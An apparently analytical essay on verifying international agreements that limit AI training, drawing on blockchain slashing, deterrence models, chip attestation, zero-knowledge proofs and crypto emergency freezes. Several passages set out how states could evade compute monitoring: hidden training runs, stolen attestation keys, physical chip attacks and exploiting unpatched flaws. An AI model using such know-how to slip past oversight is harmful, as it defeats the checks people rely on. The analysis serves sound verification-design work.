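Budish contrasts Bitcoin with a bank. A bank robber has to get past the guards and then the police, and risks prison. The police protect thousands of banks, and the threat of prison costs little as long as few people commit robbery. Budish notes that countries deter invasion in the same way, with soldiers at the border, reinforcements behind them, and the prospect of retaliation.

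One reply to Budish is more convincing for states than it was for Bitcoin. Moroz and colleagues argued that the victim of a Bitcoin theft could gather enough computing power to attack back and restore the original record. Budish answers that every large user would always have to be ready to do so, which would be a heavy burden for a bank. Major powers, however, already keep armed forces and sanctions offices ready to retaliate.

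States do much worse on the three things that Budish and colleagues say slashing requires:

| Requirement | Ethereum | An AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that identifies the guilty | Two contradictory signatures | A mismatch that may have an innocent cause |
| Notice before the guilty can escape | The protocol holds deposits for weeks | Audits may come months after the violation |
| Agreement on the consequence | The protocol deducts the money | Each government decides for itself |

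The closest equivalent to a deposit that a state could forfeit would be its chips. Aarne and Petrie describe flexHEG devices that run only with a signed license, which a government could withhold from chips that had supposedly gone missing. To penalize the government itself, a rival would have to control the licenses, and few governments would let a rival switch off their chips.

A good relationship can also act as a deposit, because a state that cheats loses the relationship's future benefits. Budish gives the standard formula from game theory. If cooperation is worth *τ* a year and a state values each year at *δ* times the one before, cheating is worthwhile only if the state gains more than *τ*/(1 − *δ*). If *δ* is 0.9, the gain must exceed ten times the yearly value of cooperation.

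But the formula assumes that the victim will still be able to withhold cooperation after the other side cheats. *STAKESURE* (2024), a paper on bribing validators, shows that a validator that takes a bribe loses its deposit only if the attack fails. Similarly, a state that gained a decisive lead in AI by cheating might be too powerful for anyone to punish.

### The chance of being caught

A state that wants to hide its cheating is what cryptographers call a covert adversary. Cankaya takes the condition for deterring one from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell:

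chance of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a state would gain 10 by cheating and lose 15 if caught, the chance of detection must be above two-thirds to deter it. Deterrence depends on what the state believes, and it will count only the penalties it expects other states to impose. The Board of the International Atomic Energy Agency took about two years to find Iran in non-compliance. The same threat deters a state much less if it expects a similar delay, or thinks there is only an even chance that others will act at all.

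Random checks supply the first term, by the same reasoning as for sampled records. If inspectors examine a random share *p* of all new chips, and *m* of the chips have a forbidden alteration, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*m*, or 63% with *p* = 1/1,000 and *m* = 1,000. (A footnote in Aarne and Petrie's report mislabels this expression as the chance of sampling none, which is 37%.) If inspectors missed half of the altered chips they examined, the chance would fall to 39%.

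The two formulas together show how large a penalty has to be. The table gives the penalty as a multiple of the gain from one altered chip, assuming that gain is the same for every altered chip.

| Altered chips | Chance of catching at least one | Penalty needed to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1,005 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1,050 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1,582 |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 5,034 |

A penalty of 2,000 would deter a state from altering 10, 100 or 1,000 chips, but not 5,000. Sampling is effective at making small violations unprofitable, but more inspections hardly help against a large one, because inspectors are already almost certain to catch it and the gain exceeds the penalty.

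The longer a hidden project runs, the more likely it is to be exposed, but the state may get what it wanted before then. If the chance of exposure is 10% each month, and the months are independent, the chance of exposure within two years is 92%.

### When racing pays

Aarne and Petrie built a simple model of this choice for agreements that use flexHEG devices. Two rival states have agreed to limit AI, and one considers breaking the agreement in secret. Once the other finds out, it drops its own limits as well and both race. The model has four quantities:

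- The value of continued cooperation, which they set at 1.
- U(W), the value of winning the race.
- P(doom), the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI. A catastrophe is worth 0, and so is losing the race.
- P(W|D), the chance that the first state to defect wins, provided there is no catastrophe.

Cooperation holds as long as defecting is worth less on average than cooperating:

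U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1

As an example, Aarne and Petrie set U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. The product of the first two terms is then 1.35, so cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 74%. They think monitoring could expose a defector quickly enough to keep the chance below 74%.

The result is sensitive to both U(W), the value of winning, and P(doom). If U(W) is 2, the limit drops to 56%, slightly better than an even race. Aarne and Petrie think U(W) could be anywhere from 2 to 10 for a state that always wants more territory and resources, and near 1 for a state content with what it has. They drew their figure for P(doom) from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They doubled this because the researchers had allowed for international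 coordination and had probably left out smaller catastrophes.

They add that governments wouldn't negotiate an agreement unless they took the danger seriously. That is true when they sign, but if the agreement prevents disasters for ten years, a new government may conclude that the danger was exaggerated. A government that put the risk at 2% and valued winning at 2 would be tempted by any chance of winning above 51%.

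If P(doom) is high enough, racing isn't worthwhile even for a state that is certain to win. Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U(W), which would be 67% in their example. But setting P(W|D) to 1 in their inequality gives U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) < 1, so the threshold is 1 − 1/U(W), or 33%. The misprint makes cooperation look more fragile than it is when U(W) is below 2, and sturdier when U(W) is above 2. It doesn't affect the 74% figure.

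The model has no separate term for the chance of detection, but it's easy to add one. Suppose a defector has a 55% chance of winning if its rival finds out early and a 95% chance otherwise. Its overall chance of winning stays below 74% if the chance of early detection is above about 52%. The 63% from the sampling example would be enough, provided the inspectors found the altered chips early.

States make a similar calculation when deciding whether to join, except that one may start ahead. A leader with an 80% chance of winning would value the race at 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08, slightly more than cooperation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions. On these numbers, the concessions would need to be worth just over 8% of what the leader gets from cooperating.

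### The value of losing

The assumption that does the most work is that losing the race is as bad as a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that correcting it could make defection more tempting. The size of the effect follows from adding a value for losing, *L*, to their inequality. With *w* for the defector's chance of winning, cooperation holds if

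(1 − P(doom)) × (*w* × U(W) + (1 − *w*) × *L*) < 1

With U(W) still at 1.5, the highest chance of winning at which cooperation holds is:

| Value of losing | If P(doom) is 10% | If P(doom) is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 74% | 95% |
| 0.25 | 69% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.75 | 48% | 90% |

At a 10% risk of catastrophe, the conclusion depends heavily on *L*, the value of losing. A state that expected to keep three-quarters of what it has if it lost would be tempted to race even with equal odds of winning. In the detection example, raising *L* from 0 to 0.5 raises the required probability of early detection from 52% to 85%. At a 30% risk, *L* hardly matters, because fear of catastrophe already keeps both states in the agreement.

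Nuclear powers may have the least to fear from losing, if their weapons would still protect them from conquest. But Aarne and Petrie also discuss AI-designed missile defenses and other technologies that could make the loser's nuclear weapons useless. A state that expected this would put *L* close to zero. The agreement's stability may therefore depend on a military forecast that the two governments disagree about.

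The model also treats defection as all or nothing. Real governments would refuse one inspection, or research how to evade the devices without doing so, and ending the agreement over that would be disproportionate. A treaty could follow Ethereum's second penalty rather than its first, imposing small penalties for isolated breaches and increasing them steeply with the share of a country's computing involved. This would also limit the damage from a false alarm.

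### Reporting or blocking

Aarne and Petrie expect verification-based agreements, whose devices only report, to be more stable than ruleset-based ones, whose devices block, because P(W|D) in their inequality is lower under verification. If a defector's rival can drop its own limits the same day, the defector gains only a short lead and P(W|D) stays near 50%. Under a ruleset, a state that has escaped the restrictions keeps its lead until its rival also finds a way around them.

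Suppose the first defector has a 55% chance of winning under a verification-based agreement and an 85% chance under a ruleset. If the value of winning, U(W), is 1.5 and the probability of doom, P(doom), is 0.1, defecting is worth 0.74 under the verification-based agreement and 1.15 under the ruleset, so only the verification-based agreement holds.

A state that defected from a ruleset would gain a smaller advantage if it had to open chips by hand, because it would free them slowly and others might notice.

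Aarne and Petrie describe a case in which blocking violations would become more important than responding to them quickly. If breaking the rules for even a short time would bring a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe, a fast response would come too late, and only blocking would offer protection. They consider this implausible at present because, with nearly real-time monitoring, the violation might have to produce that effect within a few hours.

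Rulesets also work better when the temptation to defect is strong. If winning is worth 2.5, defecting from the verification-based agreement in the example is worth 1.24, so either state would leave. The temptation is even stronger under a ruleset, but only a state that has found a way around the devices can act on it. If there is a 10% chance that some state finds one, the ruleset has a 90% chance of holding, while the verification-based agreement has already failed. A verification-based agreement is therefore the better choice between states that are fairly content with the balance of power. A ruleset may be better between states that are not, if they can be persuaded to accept it.

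If a verification-based agreement collapsed, a very fast race could follow. The model implies that this danger helps hold the agreement together, because it gives states a stronger reason not to start a race. It also makes the outcome worse if someone starts one anyway.

The case for reporting depends on speed, but the audits in Cankaya's design may happen days or years after the computation. A defector with a year's undetected lead would be nearly as well placed as one that had escaped a ruleset. States that rely on such audits would also need a quicker warning, perhaps from power sensors or intelligence agencies. But quick warnings are less reliable, and a government that dropped its limits within a day of receiving one might start the race because of a broken sensor.

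## Can trusted chips or zero-knowledge proofs replace the trusted party?

A government would have less to fear from a broken sensor if AI chips could report what they were running at any moment, in a form that nobody could forge. Nvidia's AI chips have done part of this since the H100, using built-in trusted execution environments that report what program is running. Zero-knowledge proofs could do a similar job using mathematics instead of special hardware.

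### How a chip proves what it is running

Chip makers developed these environments for cloud customers, who want to process private data on a computer that someone else owns. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how such a customer can confirm that an H100 is genuine and unaltered:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for it.
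2. When the chip starts, it tests Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the software built into it. It then combines the secret key with measurements of that firmware to make a second key, which it uses to sign reports.
3. The customer's software follows a chain of five certificates from the signing key up to Nvidia's own, and asks an Nvidia server whether Nvidia has withdrawn any of them.
4. The chip sends a signed report with 64 measurements, each including a fingerprint of some part of its firmware or settings.
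5. The customer's software downloads the correct values from Nvidia and compares them. A mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

This report covers the chip's firmware, not the customer's AI program. A second report, from a main processor made by Intel or AMD, covers the software loaded at launch. To learn which model had run, a treaty verifier would need both reports, and the launched software would have to be an approved program that logs the models it loads.

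The signatures are sound, but the keys, certificates, list of withdrawals and correct values all come from Nvidia. If Nvidia signed dishonest firmware, or a government forced it to, all five steps would still succeed, so Nvidia is a trusted party.

Outsiders can't easily check Nvidia's work either. Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University had to reconstruct the design from patents, published driver code and the messages that pass between components. They found 1,042 places in the chip's control area that outside software could still read in protected mode, and Nvidia has not published what most of that area does.

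The protection has little effect on speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that it slowed well-configured AI models by about 1–3% when answering questions and by 10–13% during training. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a vendor in this field, and they tested a single machine with eight chips. The training slowdown came entirely from encrypting traffic between chips, so a run spread over thousands of machines could slow down more. They also assumed that the protection was secure and measured only the slowdown.

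For states, security is the harder part. Nvidia's design is meant to withstand an attacker who controls the computer around the chip, but not one who opens the chip to study its insides. That limit is sensible for cloud computing, but a prover owns its chips, can accept ruining a few, and can have its best laboratory work on the problem for a year.

### Secret Network's master key

Anyone can read the transactions on an ordinary blockchain, but the Secret Network blockchain promised private smart contracts. Its validators ran computers with Intel's trusted execution environment, SGX, and each computer kept a copy of the same master key inside its protected area. Users encrypted their transactions, and only the protected areas were supposed to be able to decrypt them.

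In early October 2022, academic researchers told the developers that they had extracted the master key through a processor flaw made public on August 9. Their paper, *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, explains that the key could decrypt every private transaction since the chain began. Users' money was mostly safe because the flaw threatened privacy but not the validators' checks on balances.

Secret Network was exposed partly because it relied on Intel to decide which machines were trustworthy. Intel had originally planned to keep certifying unpatched machines until March 2023, seven months after the flaw became public, which would have given computer makers time to distribute the patch. The developers couldn't wait, so on October 4 they cancelled their own credentials with Intel's certification service, which kept all new machines out. A month later they expelled the vulnerable machines that had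 already joined.

Secret Network (2022) said it was confident that no data had leaked. It estimated that the flaw affected fewer than 5% of the machines on the network, and it could link nearly all of those to known operators. The researchers answered that nobody could be certain, since an attacker could have prepared the theft without leaving a trace on the blockchain and could still finish it at any time. The researchers have the better argument, because copying a key leaves the original in place and changing the key afterwards protects only future transactions.

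Later research, through 2025, also defeated such protections using physical access to the machines. Intel does not intend its chips to prevent physical attacks of this kind. Secret Network responded by changing its master key, pausing admission of new machines and listing the ones it trusted. It planned to admit others by vote, or automatically if they were in Microsoft's Azure cloud, because cloud companies can certify that a machine is in a secure building. Its users would then rely on Microsoft's physical security as well as Intel's chips.

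A stolen key could do more damage in a treaty. If a prover obtained the key that signs a chip's reports, the verifier would have to doubt every report from that chip since the earliest possible date of the theft. It might have to doubt other chips of the same type too. Stored network traffic would still be useful because the verifier could repeat the computation, which it can't do with only a signed report.

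Verifiers would also have to decide whether to accept chips with known flaws. For six common SGX flaws, computer makers took almost two months on average to release repairs. A verifier that rejected every unrepaired chip could shut down a large part of a country's AI industry for that long, while one that accepted them would be relying on reports that might be false. CyberLink, which sells software for playing films, chose to accept unrepaired computers, presumably because few customers would update their firmware to watch a disc. Treaty members would have a stronger reason to do the same, because they would have far more money at stake.

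### The dispute over Nvidia's chips

On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for Chinese customers to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia denied that its chips let anyone control them remotely. A few days later, its chief security officer said that chips should never contain backdoors or "kill switches".

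Nvidia could not prove that its denial was true. A report from the chip would not have helped, because the regulator suspected Nvidia, and Nvidia supplies the values used to check the report. The United States would presumably be just as suspicious of a monitoring chip made in China.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require some method of verifying where exported advanced AI chips are, to stop smuggling to China. The draft allows inspections of buildings, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's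 representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements. Nvidia has not confirmed this.

Congress had still not passed the bill in early December 2026. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defense bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The most important would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Chip Security Act is probably another, since lawmakers were considering it in November as one of three chip-security bills for the same package.

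Location signals would be useful to a treaty because they would make it harder to pass off hidden chips as lost ones. A signal alone doesn't let anyone control the chip, but a Chinese buyer has to take Nvidia's word that the firmware sending the signal does nothing else, and Nvidia has to obey American law. States would accept the same function more readily if they had negotiated it together and could both examine the firmware.

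### Open designs, duplicate chips, or neither

FlexHEG's designers would publish the design of the guarantee processor, but that is reassuring only if inspectors can confirm that the finished chip matches it. Baker and colleagues list this check among the problems that need more research. They still think that security features inside chips could eventually leave less room for error than any other layer of verification.

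Aarne and Petrie's duplicate processors, one from each rival bloc, avoid part of the problem, because each bloc needs to trust only its own.

Besides the difficulty of ruling out hidden weaknesses, Cankaya has two reasons for giving up on mutually trusted processors. Commercial suppliers probably can't hold off foreign governments, "let alone their own governments", and securing the processor isn't enough because other chips need securing too. A network tap, for example, needs another complicated chip to turn pulses of light into data before its main processor receives anything. Securing such chips well enough for even one country's own intelligence agencies takes years and expensive facilities.

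These positions overlap, because a flexHEG device with duplicate processors also lets each side rely on its own chip and compares the results, much as Cankaya's audit room does. The two designs differ mainly in what happens after a mismatch. The flexHEG device stops the AI chip, while the audit room withholds its result and the states investigate. The flexHEG device also needs a shared electronic part to compare the two outputs. Cankaya acknowledges that arms-control researchers have had some success with extremely simple chips, and comparing two streams of data is one of the simplest jobs a chip can do. If both states could trust that part, Cankaya's objection would be much weaker against the duplicate version, though they would still need to trust the sealed enclosure around it.

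Time is a bigger obstacle. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang estimate that custom chips for verification would take six to ten years to design, manufacture, certify and install. Open designs would take longer, because governments would first have to agree on them. The researchers propose an alternative to such chips, so their estimate may be pessimistic, but even half of it would mean a long wait of three to five years.

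*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes another recent design that doesn't require trusting the other side's hardware. The verifier's device records all traffic leaving the prover's computers, and the prover must show that a permitted computation would have predicted a random sample of the recorded outputs. The better the prediction, the less hidden information the outputs could contain. The prover could show this by repeating the computation in a room the verifier controls, by letting the verifier repeat it in a room the prover controls, or by supplying a zero-knowledge proof.

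### What a zero-knowledge proof covers

A zero-knowledge proof needs no protected chip. The prover does extra mathematics on its own machines and sends a short file, which anyone can check in seconds. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a system for proving claims about language models, uses the standard definition. Let *x* be a public statement, *w* the prover's secret evidence for it, and *R* the set of all pairs (*x*, *w*) in which the evidence really supports the statement. The prover shows that it knows some *w* for which (*x*, *w*) is in *R*, without revealing *w*. The proof system should have three properties:

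- **Soundness:** a prover with no valid evidence has almost no chance of producing an acceptable proof.
- **Zero knowledge:** the verifier learns nothing about *w* except that it exists and the prover knows it.
- **Succinctness:** the size of the proof and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation.

In *zkLLMPoT*, the statement to be proved includes the model's architecture, a commitment to its weights, some test material and a claimed score. The secret evidence is the weights and every intermediate result of the test. "PoT" stands for "proof of training", but the proof concerns the finished model, so a state that had trained it with ten times the permitted computing could still prove its score.

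Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' proposal, published in June 2026, does cover the training itself. The trainer commits to a limit before starting, and the proofs carry a running total:

total after step *t* = total after step *t* − 1 + computing in step *t* ≤ agreed limit

No acceptable proof exists for a step that takes the total over the limit, unless the proof system has a flaw. A rival who received valid proofs for a run would learn that it stayed within the limit but not how the model works.

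But the total covers only the declared run. A state could give its rival valid proofs for one training run and conduct another in the next room or at an undeclared site. The proofs can't rule out a second run because they contain no information about computers that weren't involved in the first. Baker and colleagues list four claims that a verifier must establish, and a zero-knowledge proof helps with the two about declared work but not the two about undeclared work.

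Even for the declared run, the proposal needs a physical check, because a trainer could otherwise invent a consistent set of commitments for computations that never happened. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would therefore put network taps on the cables between machines and require the proofs to match the traffic. The taps would also reveal extra training steps, because each step sends data between machines. An early version could instead use network cards that certify their own records, but that would mean trusting another manufacturer, and the team recommends taps against well-resourced opponents.

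### From 500,000 times to a few percent

Zero-knowledge proofs take a lot of computing time and memory because AI chips get their speed from short, rounded numbers of 8 or 16 bits, while proofs use exact arithmetic, often on numbers about 256 bits long, and must account for every intermediate value. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of fine-tuning (adjusting an already trained model) allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a model with 7 billion weights. For models of 3 to 13 billion weights, a proof takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

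In 2025 Baker and colleagues estimated that zero-knowledge proofs needed 500,000 times as much computing as the original work. They compared a system that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights with ordinary software that produced 668 tokens a second on the same type of chip. In 803 seconds, the ordinary software would produce about 536,000 tokens. The estimate assumes that each proof covers a single token, which would be right if a model's answer had to be proved one token at a time.

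But the proof covered a pass over 2,048 tokens, according to Xia and colleagues, and training uses all of them. Dividing by 2,048 reduces the overhead to a factor of about 260. That understates the overhead, because chips process existing text much faster than they generate new text. A factor of around 1,000 is more realistic for training. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also gives 1,000 or more as typical for full proofs of any computation.

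No state would accept training that cost 1,000 times as much. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues aim for an overhead of 2–10% instead, mainly by proving much less. As in Cankaya's design, the prover records everything and the verifier checks a little:

1. Before training, the trainer commits to the data, the starting weights and a description of the procedure.
2. During training, the chips make commitments to six sets of intermediate results in each layer of the model at every step.
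3. The auditor picks some steps and some entries at random. The trainer repeats that part of the work and proves that the chosen entries follow from the committed ones.

Proving a whole step would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000, even if the proof covered only a sample of the entries. At that price, proving all 100,000 steps of a large run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the $100 million the run itself might cost. The proposed budget covers ten whole steps and 10,600 smaller checks for about $326,000. If the trainer cheated in ten of the 100,000 steps, 10,000 checks spread at random over the run would have about a 63% chance of hitting at least one of those steps. If the trainer cheated in 1% of the steps, the checks would almost certainly hit one.

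The headline figure of 2–10% combines one measurement with several estimates:

| Source of cost | Share of training cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Making the computation exactly repeatable | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight chips |
| Committing to intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Estimated |
| Proving the sampled work | About 0.3% | Estimated |
| Storing recent weights | Under 0.1% | Estimated |

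The measured overhead rose with the length of the training texts, from 1.6% at 2,048 tokens to 8.2% at 8,192. The test also didn't split each layer of the model among several chips, as large runs commonly do. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say this could add 6–10% until someone writes better software for it. The total could therefore stay below 10%, but that is far from certain.

A larger uncertainty is whether the proofs will work at all. About two-thirds of the computing in each training step goes into the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues know of no zero-knowledge proof of a complete backward pass in the arithmetic that AI chips use, even for a model with a million weights. They call this their riskiest milestone and say that a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. They hope to have a deployable proof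 of concept in about three years. It would cover only the simplest kind of large training run, leaving out three things that developers of leading models increasingly rely on: reinforcement learning, runs spread over several data centers, and models that use only some of their weights for each token.

Proofs about a model's answers are more advanced. Xia and colleagues cite the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens a second for a model with 31 billion weights on one H100. That is about 20 times faster per token than the system behind Baker and colleagues' estimate, although the tests used different chips and settings. An agreement that allowed only approved models to run might therefore be able to use zero-knowledge proofs sooner than one that limited training.

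Anchuri and colleagues verify a model's answers by checking a few random paths through the model, which takes milliseconds instead of minutes. The method reveals some of the model's internal values, so a state could use it only where its rival couldn't see those values.

### A mistake in Zcash's setup

A proof system can also be unsound without anyone knowing. Zcash is a cryptocurrency that uses zero-knowledge proofs to hide who pays whom and how much. Its first version, launched in 2016, needed a one-time setup to generate the public values for making and checking proofs. Six people ran the setup, and they could have cheated only if all six colluded.

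In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash, discovered that the setup had also produced values it should have left out. Anyone who understood their significance could have used them to forge proofs and create counterfeit coins. The mistake came from the academic paper that described the proof system, and specialists had overlooked it for years. The company told almost nobody, replaced the system that October, and disclosed the flaw in February 2019.

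The company found no sign of counterfeiting. But the proofs that protected users' privacy would also have hidden forged coins, so it had to rely on indirect evidence, such as the total amount leaving the private accounts. Treaty verifiers who saw only proofs would have the same difficulty, because they couldn't go back and look for signs that one was false.

Sharing the setup among six people protected Zcash against dishonest participants, but all six followed the same flawed instructions, so they were no better protection against that mistake than one person. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that every auditor use the same public program to check proofs. States could examine the program in advance, and using two separately written programs would catch some coding errors, but neither precaution would necessarily reveal a mistake in the underlying mathematics.

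The best protection against such a mistake is to keep enough data to prove everything again with a better system. The proposal includes storage for the weights from only the latest 100 steps, about 81 terabytes for a model with 405 billion weights. Proving older steps again would require a larger archive or repeating parts of the run. Storing the weights from all 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes. At the price per petabyte that Cankaya and colleagues used for traffic records, the hard drives would cost about €1.4 million, a small addition to the cost of a $100 million training run.

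## Why do emergency powers return?

When a flaw has already cost people money and the rules offer no remedy, someone has to decide whether to undo the damage. Ethereum's community first faced that decision in June 2016. The DAO, an investment fund whose code could not be changed, had collected ether worth about $150 million, roughly 14% of all ether. On June 17 an attacker exploited a flaw in the code to move about 3.6 million ether, worth some $50 million, into a separate account.

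The fund's own rules locked the stolen ether in that account for about four weeks, which gave people time to argue. Some thought the investors had agreed to live with the code, flaws included. Others thought it absurd to let a thief keep so much of the currency on a technicality. In an informal vote weighted by ether, 87% favored reversing the theft, although the voters held only about 5.5% of all ether. On July 20 most operators switched to new software that moved the fund's ether to a contract from which investors could withdraw it. The theft stayed in the record, but it no longer affected anyone's balance. A minority rejected the new software and kept the old chain running as Ethereum Classic, where the theft was not reversed.

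Nobody could impose this reversal, because each operator chose which software to run. Ten years later, a similar intervention on another network required nine people.

### Nine signatures on Arbitrum

Arbitrum One is a "layer-2" network, which processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum and records the results on Ethereum. Holders of its token, ARB, govern it through the Arbitrum DAO (unrelated to the 2016 fund) and elect a 12-member Security Council. In an emergency, nine members can replace the network's core software immediately, without a vote by token holders.

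Some of the ether from the KelpDAO theft ended up on Arbitrum. About sixty hours after the theft, the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million, out of the thieves' account without their signature. Arbitrum Foundation's *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026) describes how the council did this in one Ethereum transaction. It changed the contract that carries messages from Ethereum to Arbitrum so that the council could order a transfer in the thieves' name, sent the ether to an address that only a further governance decision could unlock, and then restored the original contract. The blockchain records the transfer at 03:35 UTC on April 21. The Foundation's post gives a time almost a day later, but The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026) appeared within an hour of the recorded time.

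The freeze caught about a quarter of the stolen funds. The thieves moved the rest soon afterwards. By the next morning, according to BlockSec, they had spread about 50,000 ether over 103 addresses or were still doing so.

*Arbitrum Froze $70M of Stolen Funds. Was it Wrong?* (Capozzalo and Russo, 2026) collects the arguments on both sides. Haseeb Qureshi of the investment firm Dragonfly defended the freeze, saying, "Decentralization is not a suicide pact." Supporters pointed out that the money was headed to a sanctioned government, that the council had touched no other account, and that it could not spend what it froze. Michael Egorov of the exchange Curve replied that a chain whose council can freeze anyone is "not neutral infrastructure". Critics were less worried about the council becoming corrupt than about it complying if a court or government, having seen it use the power, demanded that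 it freeze a dissident's funds.

Supporters of the freeze were judging one decision, while critics were judging the power behind it, so both have a point. BlockSec thought the freeze was probably right, but said the same method could move any asset on Arbitrum One and that only norms restrained the council. Nobody had published those norms. In replies to the Arbitrum Foundation's post, people who approved of the freeze asked when the council may act, who may ask it to act, and how soon a vote must follow. One reply said the community had been lucky that the council had honest intentions.

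*From Debate to Design* (2026), a guide for lawyers who advise such networks, lists four things that made the freeze defensible: a known culprit, evidence from law enforcement, no effect on bystanders, and prompt disclosure. It warns that an action lacking any of them would be much harder to defend. An AI emergency could easily lack a known culprit, because governments might not know for days whose system was causing the trouble. The response could easily affect bystanders too, since a general pause would stop everyone's computers.

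### What happened to the frozen money

The token holders still had to decide where the ether should go. The obvious recipient was DeFi United, a relief fund for the theft's victims. It had secured over $300 million by April 30, according to Travers Smith's *DeFi exploits, on-chain interventions, and the private key* (2026). The plan to send the ether there won 90.96% of the vote, according to The Block's *Arbitrum DAO approves $70 million ETH release for Kelp DAO recovery* (2026).

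By then an American court order stood in the way. On May 1, lawyers for people who had won terrorism judgments against North Korea and Iran served a restraining notice on the Arbitrum DAO. The Defiant's *Court greenlights Arbitrum DAO vote to move $71M in recovered Kelp ETH* reports that they relied on the public attribution of the theft to North Korea. The attribution that had helped justify the freeze now gave people with no connection to the theft a claim on the money. According to ForkLog, the order treated the DAO as a general partnership, a legal form in which members can be personally liable. The court later allowed a transfer to a wallet controlled by Aave LLC, which had to hold the ether while the court deliberated. The proposal *[Constitutional] AIP* (2026) put this revised plan to the token holders.

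In October 2026 the council used the same method again, freezing 8,426 ether and 74.6 million ARB after the theft from the exchange Binance. Binance asked for the assets back on November 5. 蕃新聞's *幣安提案Arbitrum DAO 取回遭凍結8,426枚ETH與ARB* (2026) reports that Binance expected the procedure to take about 49 days. A court in Abu Dhabi's financial zone issued an injunction on November 18. CoinLab's *Arbitrum DAO vote to give Binance 8,426 ETH, 74.6M ARB hits quorum* (2026) reports that the vote reached the required turnout on December 2 and was due to close two days later, and that any transfer would have to wait at least another 18 days.

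The council can freeze assets quickly, but owners may wait months to get them back, and courts may decide the outcome. A mistaken freeze can do lasting harm even if it is called temporary.

Arbitrum's share of the Binance rescue was also small. The most effective emergency powers belonged to two ordinary companies, Tether and Circle, which issue the two largest dollar-backed cryptocurrencies. They can block any balance of their own coins, and they began doing so within an hour. Basis Desk's *Tether, Circle, Arbitrum Freeze 44% of Stolen Binance Funds* (2026), citing the analysis company Elliptic, reports that the two companies and the council froze about 44% of the $6.43 billion stolen, or roughly $2.8 billion. The assets frozen on Arbitrum were worth about $30 million, or 1% of the frozen total.

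### Aave's frozen bystanders

Aave used its own emergency powers in April, with a much wider effect. On April 19, a group called the Protocol Guardian froze all lending against rsETH, the token stolen from KelpDAO. The next day, Aave froze ether lending on five blockchains, where its pools had held about $6.7 billion in ether before the attack.

The second freeze had a good reason, because unbacked rsETH still counted as good collateral. But the attackers had borrowed only about 2% of the Ethereum pool and 22% of the Arbitrum pool. Most customers who lost normal use of their deposits had never owned rsETH. Aave reopened its main Ethereum market on April 21, but BlockSec found the other five affected markets still frozen a day later. Deposits at Aave had fallen by about $10 billion since the theft, according to Capozzalo and Russo.

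Some slower decisions had made the emergency worse. In January, Aave's voters had raised the amount customers could borrow against rsETH from 92.5% to 93% of its value. Its competitor Spark allowed 72%. A thief with worthless collateral valued at $100 could therefore take $93 from Aave but only $72 from Spark. The power to pause a market is a poor substitute for a safety margin, and having it may tempt people to accept a thinner margin.

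Aave's community can also discuss a freeze at length when no theft is under way. In November 2026 the risk-analysis company LlamaRisk proposed freezing three other tokens, affecting $538.6 million in collateral, according to EconoTimes' *LlamaRisk Proposes Aave Freezes Affecting $538.6 Million in Collateral* (2026). A post signed as the founder of StakeWise, which issues one of the tokens, asked for a separate vote on that token. There was no time for such an objection before the April freezes.

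### Why the override survives

Designers of trustless systems keep adding emergency powers partly because their rules can't cover every case. The DAO's programmers did not foresee the flaw that emptied it, and Ethereum's users could not have relied on a rule written in advance to decide how to respond. Ordinary decision-making is also too slow for emergencies. Arbitrum's full procedure takes about seven weeks, while the KelpDAO thieves needed about a day to disperse most of the funds the council had missed.

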